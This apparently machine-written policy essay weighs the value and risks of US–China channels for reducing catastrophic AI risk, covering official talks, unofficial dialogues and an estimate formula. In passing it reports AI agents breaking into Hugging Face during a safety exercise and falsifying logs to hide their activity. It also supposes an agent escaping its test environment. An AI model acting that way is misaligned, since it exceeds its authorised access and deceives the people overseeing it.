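# How much channels to Chinese policymakers matter for reducing catastrophic AI risk

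## What channels to Beijing are and where official talks stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and since 2023 their governments have talked about AI's dangers, with long gaps between talks. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries also hold their own meetings. People who work on catastrophic AI risk disagree about how much these contacts matter. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes very large loss of life or a lasting loss of human control, whether by misuse, by accident or through conflict.

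The disagreement is about how much difference one more link to Chinese policymakers would make, given the links that already exist, and whether that difference is worth the money, time and political exposure. The answer depends partly on how China could be involved in a catastrophe and partly on what the two governments already tell each other.

### Three routes to harm

The most direct risk is that a Chinese model causes a catastrophe. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. A terrorist group could remove the safeguards from such a model and use it to attack a power grid, or a developer could lose control of a system it was still testing. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons among the worries that both countries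 share. In an April 2026 memo described by the Los Angeles Times, the White House science office also accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (to copy a model's performance cheaply by training another on its answers) and of stripping out security protocols in the process. The office did not claim in the memo that the Chinese government endorsed this.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the current talks, goes much further. In an interview quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he attributed "any SI-based attack that you see" to Chinese models (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). As a general claim, this is false. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety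 exercise (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Hugging Face's chief executive later told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model to defend itself because closed American models had refused to help (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

China could also matter as a rival. A laboratory that expects a competitor to release first has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and a government that fears losing has a reason to let it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". Analysts disagree about whether Chinese leaders see the same race, though a race can reduce caution even if only one side believes in it. Scott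 Kennedy, of the same think tank, says China is competing in many races, focused more on factories and robotics than on general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China trails by choice.

The remaining route is a misread incident. Suppose that an AI agent under test in California escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital network in Chengdu. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have no sure way to tell whether it was accidental or ordered. VOA reports that the agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Bessent has said that one purpose of the new talks is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in remarks carried by The Straits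 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A misread incident could unfold in hours, whereas a race or an unsafe release builds over months, so a channel that helps with one kind of problem may be no help with the other.

### Who talks to whom

A channel is a standing way for people outside China to exchange information with those who make or shape Chinese AI policy. Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between government representatives acting for their states. The clearest AI example is the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where US and Chinese delegations discussed only AI.

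An unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, is a series of meetings among scientists, scholars or former officials who do not speak for their states. If serving officials attend in a private capacity, it is usually called Track 1.5. One Track 2 series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023. Its early participants included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group signed a statement, not binding on any government, on "red lines", things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval.

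People move between these worlds, and influence is hard to trace. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI must "demonstrably" remain under human control, and a day later President Xi Jinping used similar words at the White House. Roytburg thinks Xi borrowed the wording from Bengio. That may be right, but Chinese diplomats had already used nearly the same phrase in their Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so the similarity is weak evidence of persuasion.

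On the Chinese side several groups of people share the subject:

- The foreign ministry led the delegation in Geneva and publishes the official summaries ("readouts") of leaders' meetings.
- The economic team, under Vice Premier He Lifeng, now runs the official AI dialogue opposite Bessent; the commerce ministry announced its first session.
- The ministries and agencies that fund and regulate the technology, among them the industry and science ministries and the internet regulator, sent officials to Geneva.
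- Scholars at state-linked institutes, such as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, advise officials and make up much of the Chinese attendance at unofficial dialogues.
- Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train and release the models but do not speak for the state.

The AI talks have moved from the foreign ministry to the economic team, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* places preparations for them within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. This gives AI a regular place on the agenda of very senior officials. But the same negotiators also bargain over tariffs, so a trade dispute could plausibly hold up the AI talks too.

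### Official contacts since 2023

The record of official contact on AI is short:

- November 2023, Woodside, California: President Joe Biden and Xi held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI and authorised a diplomatic effort to follow, the Los Angeles Times recalls.
- May 2024, Geneva: a large American delegation came to discuss runaway AI and found its Chinese counterparts more interested in export controls.
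- November 2024, Peru: Biden and Xi agreed that AI should stay out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.
- 2025: the talks lapsed after Donald Trump took office, although Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that he had urged the incoming team to continue them.
- May 2026, Beijing: officials explored an emergency line for AI before Trump's state visit, after alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results of the visit does not mention AI.
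- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and on a line for warning of AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi met for about an hour beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and, by American accounts, agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI.

Apart from Geneva, every meeting on this list was a leaders' summit at which AI shared the table with trade, Taiwan or Iran.

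### What the governments agreed in September and November 2026

The official record for September consists of a fact sheet that the White House issued late on 25 September and a version that China's State Council published the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. For November, the Chinese account is the readout of the meeting, but much of the American account consists of remarks that Bessent and Trump made to reporters after they returned home.

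| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line (September) | A two-way line for "SI incidents" | A two-way line for "AI incidents" |
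| Military use (November) | Humans always involved; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Not in the published readout |
| Control of AI (November) | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Closer coordination to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |

The September texts match on substance and differ only in small ways. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, which politely avoids adopting it. The texts also differ on timing, since "by November" would allow an earlier meeting than "in November". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to mean the leaders' meeting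 in Shenzhen, so the form of the next exchange was also open to interpretation.

Bessent and He had laid the groundwork in New York a few days before the summit. Bessent said he had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, and China's commerce ministry afterwards announced that the two sides had held their "first" AI dialogue, Roytburg reports. That count omits the earlier talks in Geneva. Neither government said which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

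Trump played down the agreement. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. According to Al Bayan, he told reporters afterwards that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the matter. Chinese officials were more positive, and by 28 September they were calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

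Expectations rose before Shenzhen when Bessent said, in a speech in New York on 10 November, that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This would be much more useful for safety than a general exchange of views, because testing is how a laboratory finds out whether a model is dangerous. Neither government has since announced an exchange of best practices.

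China's readout of the meeting called for coordination on AI risk but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The omission was striking because three days earlier the Trump administration had announced new limits on Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Chinese officials had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times also reports that the two sides have agreed "in principle to explore" the warning line, which is weaker than the agreement to establish it in the September texts.

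Bessent made the most concrete claim from Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If his account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 understanding in Peru, which covered only nuclear weapons.

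There are good reasons not to take the understanding at face value yet. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that more than a week later neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" could describe an officer who weighs each strike or one who approves whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

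Trump's own remarks seem inconsistent. In his APEC speech in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not permit it. On 20 November, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described this change of position as significant but empty of detail. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump may object to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents, or he may have no settled policy. Outsiders cannot tell until the two governments publish a text.

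### The second round of the dialogue, and Miami

UDN reports that both sides confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, separate from the leaders' summit in Shenzhen eight days earlier, and that the two teams would settle the agenda and participants beforehand. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, also treats the session as still to come. The new dialogue's only confirmed session is the one in September. Whether the delegations met in November, and what they may have decided, is unconfirmed.

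The next occasion is the G20 summit, which the United States hosts near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). American officials had cut back the G20 agenda by July and presented the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to sources cited in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The known topics are both about trade: the final tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne.

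Observers disagree about what such frequent summits achieve. China's foreign ministry says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but it has given no details or timetable. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, who thinks Xi is aiming for delay and wants "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at the Tsinghua centre, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are worth having if they build enough working mechanisms that presidents no longer need to step into every dispute.

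### What sceptics and defenders of channels claim

Sceptics of further channels make three arguments. The first is that American laboratories lead, so people in California and Washington make the decisions that most affect catastrophic risk, and effort spent on Beijing is effort taken from them. Bessent and Trump both assert that America leads, but they conclude that it must keep its lead. The second argument is that if Xi and a few people around him settle the important questions, the scholars and mid-level officials whom outsiders can meet have little to offer. Finally, some sceptics argue that Chinese regulators study what Western governments and companies adopt and adapt it for themselves, so a good rule written at home will reach China without anyone promoting it there.

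Defenders of these channels say they have three uses. The most ambitious is to prepare a limit on dangerous AI, or a pause, meaning an agreed halt to training or deploying models above a stated level. Neither country is likely to accept such terms without verification, a way for each to check that the other is complying, and that would require Chinese consent and expertise. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sketched such a path to the Security Council in September. The path would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add systems for checking them, and then a global alert system.

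A more modest use is warning in a crisis, so that officials who learn of an AI incident can tell their counterparts what it is before those counterparts draw their own conclusions. The incident channel agreed in September is meant for this, though the two sides have yet to agree what should be reported through it. Defenders also argue that channels prepare negotiators and crisis managers, who do better if they already know whom to call and whom to believe. That trust takes years to build, they say, so the work has to begin long before it shows results.

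## How to estimate the value and the cost of one more channel

The marginal value of a channel is the difference it makes, given the channels that already exist. People easily overstate it, because a meeting about a large problem feels important whether or not it changes anything. Breaking the estimate into steps and putting a number on each can help. The numbers will be guesses, but they can still show where two people disagree.

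### A chain of conditional probabilities

A new channel lowers catastrophic risk only if the outcome depends on a Chinese decision, the channel changes that decision, and nothing else would have changed it. To estimate the gain, multiply the probabilities of these steps (each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold) by the amount of risk that the better decision removes. Then subtract the harm that the channel might do:

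Net value = dependence × influence × irreplaceability × risk removed − expected harm

- Dependence is the probability that the outcome turns on a decision in China, such as whether a company publishes a dangerous model's parameters or how Beijing responds to an intrusion.
- Influence is the probability that the channel changes that decision for the better.
- Irreplaceability is the probability that no other contact, official or unofficial, would have produced the same change.
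- Risk removed is how far the better decision lowers the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points.
- Expected harm is the chance that the channel backfires, multiplied by the risk that the backfire adds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose dependence is 0.4, influence is 0.05 and irreplaceability is 0.3, and the better decision removes 2 percentage points of risk. The expected gain is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.012 percentage points, or 1.2 in 10,000. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a backlash that adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. The expected harm is 0.4 in 10,000, which leaves a net value of 0.8 in 10,000.

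Now suppose that the two governments have started talking, so that some other contact would probably have changed the decision anyway. If irreplaceability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the gain falls to 0.4 in 10,000 and the net value is zero. Other changes to the example matter just as much:

| Change to the invented example | Gain (per 10,000) | Expected harm (per 10,000) | Net value (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
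| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Irreplaceability 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Influence 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| Influence 0.1 instead of 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Chance of backlash 6% instead of 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

In this example, whether the channel is worth having depends on whether it has a 1% or a 10% chance of changing a decision. Reasonable people might guess either number, and it would be very hard to tell from evidence which is closer to the truth for a typical channel.

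Splitting a claim into many steps can also make the estimate too low. The product of enough modest probabilities is always tiny, and the estimator may forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If a channel did change a decision by Xi's inner circle, it must be an unusually good channel, and it is less likely that some other contact would have had the same effect.

The example also follows only one route to harm, but a channel might help to delay an unsafe release, calm a race and explain a misread incident. A full estimate would repeat the calculation for each route and add the results, though the sum would be rough because different routes could prevent the same catastrophe. The formula also counts only Chinese decisions, so it would miss some of the value of a channel that improved American rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that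 the United States could learn from parts of China's regulatory system, such as its rules for labelling AI-generated content and its emerging safeguards for AI agents.

Most arguments about channels are about one or two of these inputs. If American laboratories lead by enough, American decisions settle the outcome and dependence is low. If Xi and a few people around him decide everything that matters, outsiders who meet scholars have little influence. If China adopts good Western rules without prompting, irreplaceability is low. The Carnegie Endowment says that China's AI policy community has no trouble adapting good American ideas, which gives this last argument some support.

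The defenders' arguments are reasons to raise the same inputs. A verifiable limit on AI would need Beijing's consent, which raises dependence, and it might remove a lot of risk. A crisis line could also remove a lot of risk if it stopped an accident from becoming a conflict, though an official line makes an unofficial channel easier to replace. The claim that trust takes years to build supports a higher estimate of influence, because officials listen to people they know, and of irreplaceability, because nobody can make up for a missing relationship in the middle of a crisis.

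### The 80,000 Hours assessment

*China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats safety as a global public good. It argues that a country that slows down to be careful bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, so countries will do too little unless they coordinate. The two governments distrust each other, so coordination will take deliberate effort. The guide points to growing Chinese interest in AI safety as a sign that the problem is "somewhat tractable". It recommends the work to people well suited to it, but describes its own investigation as shallow.

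The guide gives four conditions for a person in this field to have an outsized impact:

- They are in a position to influence key decisions about AI when those decisions come up.
- They have the judgement and expertise to push the decisions in a good direction.
- Advanced AI turns out to have major downsides or upsides.
- The coordination problem is solvable, but would not solve itself.

80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold, so it expects one person's median impact to be small. It still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if they did hold. This is consistent with the formula. In the invented example, the channel makes a difference in only 0.6% of possible futures, so the median gain is zero even though the average is positive.

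The formula assumes that a changed decision is a better one, which depends on the adviser's judgement. A persuasive adviser who is wrong could make things worse. For example, if a respected foreign scientist convinced Chinese regulators to rely on a safety test that dangerous models can pass, the channel would make the world less safe.

Someone who learns Mandarin and AI policy can use both elsewhere if coordination fails, and 80,000 Hours counts these backup options in favour of the career path. A failed dialogue leaves less that can be reused, so a recommendation of the career is not an endorsement of every new dialogue.

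### Why few workers need not mean high marginal value

80,000 Hours also argues that the field is neglected. It guesses that fewer than 1,000 people in the world work full-time on AI governance, and that less than 10% of them, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. But the guess dates to 2021 and draws on a count from that October, which found three people working on China-related topics among 60 staff at two organisations. In a sample that small, one or two more people would have changed the percentage a lot. 80,000 Hours has since added events from 2025 to the guide but has kept the old count.

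A newer headcount is hard to find, but grants give some idea of scale. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The four grants total about $1.6 million. By comparison, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which describes many of its figures as best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025.

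Suppose that those four grants bought the net gain in the example, 0.8 in 10,000. Coefficient's $400 million would have had to lower catastrophic risk by about 2 percentage points to do as well per dollar. The 0.8 is made up, but dialogues are cheap enough that even a slim chance of success could justify the money. People's time and the harm a channel can do are therefore probably more serious concerns than the money.

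One more person or dialogue can do a lot of good when many useful tasks are waiting for someone to do them. But every channel needs people on the Chinese side, and there may not be many scholars who both understand frontier models and advise the government. A new dialogue may just take more time from professors who already attend several.

There may also be few workers because there are few good openings. In its 2018 guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, 80,000 Hours wanted at least 10 people in its community to gain good knowledge of China within a few years. It thought that producing these few specialists might require a wider network of more than 100 people.

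Headcounts also exclude official talks. When Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue in September 2026, the number of people working in unofficial dialogues did not change, but the chance that someone else would deliver the same message probably rose.

### A channel as an option

In some ways a channel is like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a set price. The holder pays for the option in advance, and it often expires worthless, but it can be worth a great deal if prices move far enough. A channel's funders also pay in advance, and they benefit only if a Chinese decision matters and the channel can reach the people making it.

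The state of official talks today therefore matters less than their state when the decision comes. Official talks lapsed in 2025, but some research links survived. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting at which researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars at Fudan University compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that official talks will have lapsed again when the decision comes, and that irreplaceability is 0.5 if they have and 0.1 if they haven't. The average irreplaceability is then 0.22, which gives a net value of about 0.5 in 10,000 in the invented example, instead of zero.

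Official talks can also continue but leave necessary work undone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Otherwise, an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Scholars could do some of the preparation. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, says an existing unofficial dialogue has already produced research reports on AI terminology. Negotiators will need that terminology to agree on what counts as an incident. But this supports keeping an existing dialogue more than it supports starting another.

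Channels are riskier than the comparison with options suggests. The buyer of an option can lose only its price, but a channel can add risk. The seller of an option also has to honour it, while Beijing can close its side of a channel whenever it likes. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

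In July 2026, a commission that advises the US Congress on China sent its first delegation there in seven years, but some of the leading technology companies would not meet it (Razdan 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The commission studies China's military and technological development, so companies had more reason to avoid it than to avoid a group of scientists. Even so, a channel that depends on company researchers may be unavailable in the crisis it was meant for.

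### Beijing may see foreign influence

Suppose a Western foundation funded several AI safety institutes in Beijing. Chinese security officials could easily suspect a foreign attempt to slow down a strategic industry. They might then suppress safety research in general, including work that began without foreign help, leaving China with less of it than if the foundation had funded nothing.

China's security officials worry about foreign contacts. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of threats to China that included foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). A year earlier, his ministry had warned that foreign spies pose as scholars and NGO workers, according to Du's *China's Ministry of State Security reminds the public of potential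 espionage* (2025). In June 2026 it added that foreign agencies recruit people in China through paid research assignments, as reported in Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). A foreign dialogue that commissions papers from Chinese scholars could look a lot like such recruitment.

The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) reports that Chinese security officials detained U Min Zin, an American doctoral student at Berkeley, in Kunming on 3 June 2026 on suspicion of espionage. In September, new rules allowed exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

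None of this is direct evidence of a backlash against AI safety. Min Zin was studying China's role in Myanmar, and the travel rules are mainly meant to stop technology and talent from leaving. There seems to be no documented case in which Beijing shut down AI safety work because foreigners took part.

The best evidence on safety work itself points the other way. Senior Chinese figures took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed an international statement on extinction risk from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that their inclusion helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth. This was before the 2026 restrictions, so it may be a poor guide to how the security ministry would react now.

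The form of the channel probably matters more than its existence. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours advised against broad outreach in China, arguing that a bad first impression is hard to correct and that a blacklisting is "nearly irreversible". It preferred a few strong connections with experts. The advice was about outreach for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, but the reasoning applies at least as well to AI. A few invited scientists meeting openly with known Chinese institutions are much less alarming than a foreign funding programme.

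### Technical knowledge may leak

American officials fear the opposite, that China will learn too much. ODNI's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, describes a professor at a US university who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and surveil Uyghurs. The case involved a research collaboration rather than a policy dialogue, but it shows how material one scientist gives another can end up with the police.

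A contact may also be fake from the start. An FBI bulletin of June 2026 warned that fake consulting firms and think tanks were offering Americans with security clearances money for reports, according to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that two Republican senators demanded to know how companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI stop employees with ties to China from misusing access to advanced systems.

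For most existing dialogues, the risk of leaks seems small. Participants who compare regulations are discussing public documents, and getting Chinese officials to adopt an American safety rule is roughly the purpose of the dialogue. A company that wants to copy an American model can learn far more by querying the model, as the White House has accused Chinese firms of doing, than by sending someone to a conference.

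More useful exchanges would also be more sensitive. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to include examples of dangerous help. Details of how a laboratory secures its models would help a Chinese laboratory protect its own, but would also help a thief. Participants can lower the risk by sharing testing methods without the results, and by having export-control lawyers read technical material beforehand. But a channel that discusses only public documents will probably have less influence, so gaining more influence means accepting some of this risk.

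### Participants may lose clearances or standing

Working on channels can hurt a person's career. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who has suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get a US security clearance. Someone also told 80,000 Hours that even a visit could exclude a person from some Western government jobs. This also matters for the channel, because Washington has to trust whoever brings back a message from Beijing.

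In April 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts to a Senate panel discussion on the existential risks of AI. They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs an AI governance committee backed by the science ministry, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) reported that critics attacked the event before it began. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that Americans should ask questions about AI but not partner with adversaries in those discussions.

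The attacks continued for months. On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the debate about American data centres, citing the panel. Cotton (2026) relied partly on a report in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". In July, Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues asked for a similar investigation, and Gooden has also introduced a bill that would require think tanks and nonprofits to disclose foreign funding (Office of Rep. Gooden's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*).

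Cotton's evidence against the two scholars was their ties to the Chinese state, though he acknowledged that nobody in the alleged network had been charged under the law on foreign agents. The ties are real, but they are also the reason to talk to the scholars, because a Chinese expert with no link to the government would be politically safer for an American senator to meet but much less useful as a channel. Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on new data centres a month earlier, which made it easy for opponents to treat a discussion of safety as part of a campaign to slow American AI.

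Contact with China has also gained political support. On 18 September, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) announced an appeal for talks. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Trump agreed to a dialogue later that month, which should make it harder to call such contact disloyal. But Democrats led these appeals and Republicans led the calls for investigations, so taking part could still help someone's standing with one party and hurt it with the other.

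Time in China does not always rule out a government career. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Matthew Pottinger, who worked as a journalist in Beijing until 2005 and later became deputy national security adviser. It expects people who have worked for organisations affiliated with the Chinese government to have more trouble. Someone who wants to work on channels and later join the government should probably ask how a post at a Chinese university would affect their chances before accepting it.

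### Freelancers may send confused signals

The more people carry messages, the more likely it is that one of them gets something wrong. If ten groups talk to Chinese officials separately, and each has a 5% chance of misrepresenting American policy in a damaging way, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. 80,000 Hours warns about this kind of unilateral action, and advises people to build a network they can consult and to avoid acting alone even when they think they are right.

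The Sanders panel could have caused such a misunderstanding. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Xue used the panel to argue for "safe zones" of cooperation on AI safety. An official in Beijing might have taken the invitation as a sign that Washington was softening, even though the White House opposed Sanders's approach. There is no evidence that anyone made this mistake, and an experienced America-watcher would know that one senator does not set policy.

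Governments can also confuse each other when no unofficial participants are involved. An unofficial participant can at least say they don't speak for the state, and can explore ideas that a diplomat couldn't raise without appearing to make an offer. The risk of confusion is lower if participants tell their own government what they plan to discuss and report back afterwards. But this makes them look less independent, and Chinese security officials already suspect that foreign scholars work for intelligence agencies.

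### Talks may become cover for delay

Dialogue can also take the place of action. A government that wants no limits on AI can point to its talks as proof that it takes the risk seriously, and the other side may put off tougher measures to keep the talks friendly. Kuo Yu-jen, for example, suspects that Xi wants to keep talking to gain time. Chinese officials could suspect the same of Trump, since he wanted to leave AI policy as it was.

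Delay does harm only if the governments would otherwise have acted sooner. When official talks lapsed in 2025, the two governments did not reach a stronger agreement another way. Delay would do much more harm if negotiators had a workable limit ready and one side sent it to yet another working group. Unofficial dialogues give governments a weaker excuse for inaction than official ones, because most voters and legislators have never heard of them. Their organisers can still guard against delay by promising a specific result by a set date, such as a shared definition of a reportable AI incident within a year, and by closing the dialogue if they miss the deadline.

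## The argument that American laboratories lead

So far, the most dangerous abilities have appeared first in American models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023, and the best performers have consistently been closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the jumps made by two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest AISI has seen. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

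Sceptics of channels conclude that the first model able to escape its developer's control or design a new pathogen, if one is ever built, will probably be American. An American company would decide how to test it and whether to release it, and the US government would decide whether to intervene. By the time a Chinese laboratory had something similar, people would either have learned to handle such models or have suffered the catastrophe. On this view, dependence in the formula above is close to zero, so effort belongs in Washington and San Francisco.

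The argument is a good one for loss of control, because nobody yet understands the first system of its kind. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker needs only a good enough model, not the best one. Even if American decisions matter far more overall, dialogues with Chinese policymakers are so cheap that they could still be the better use of a little more money.

### If China only follows

Another version of the argument is that Chinese models matter but are copies of American ones. If Chinese laboratories wait for American laboratories to show what works and then imitate it, slowing the American laboratories would also slow the Chinese ones, without anyone having to ask Beijing to act.

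The essayist Gwern described such a China in a November 2024 thread, which Larks (2024) reposted almost in full in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern was summarising Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in China. Gwern wrote that Chinese science avoids daring leaps but does superb follow-up work once it has a clear target, and that nobody there will spend a billion dollars on one training run without approval from the very top. In this account, China has no crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), because its leaders assume they can catch up a few years later and make the money.

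Gwern was criticizing Americans who wanted an AI race, and pointed out that a race is easy to win when only one side is competing. He was not writing about channels to Chinese policymakers.

Hsu's own account, in the transcript of his podcast Manifold, is quite different. He did report "quiet confidence" among the investors and technologists he met in Beijing, but they were confident that China would do the AI training it needed and would not "fall way behind" in the race for AGI. He said the government had national plans to build and power data centres and to make the chips for them at home. His "mafia" remark referred to professors who promote their former students and chase citation counts. He thought this held back fundamental science, but not applied science or big projects, and he added that it was spreading in the West too.

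After Gwern's thread spread, Hsu posted a clarification, which a commenter copied below Larks's post. He wrote that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI and will go after obvious wins in a coordinated way. China as he describes it sounds more like a competitor with fewer chips than a country content to wait.

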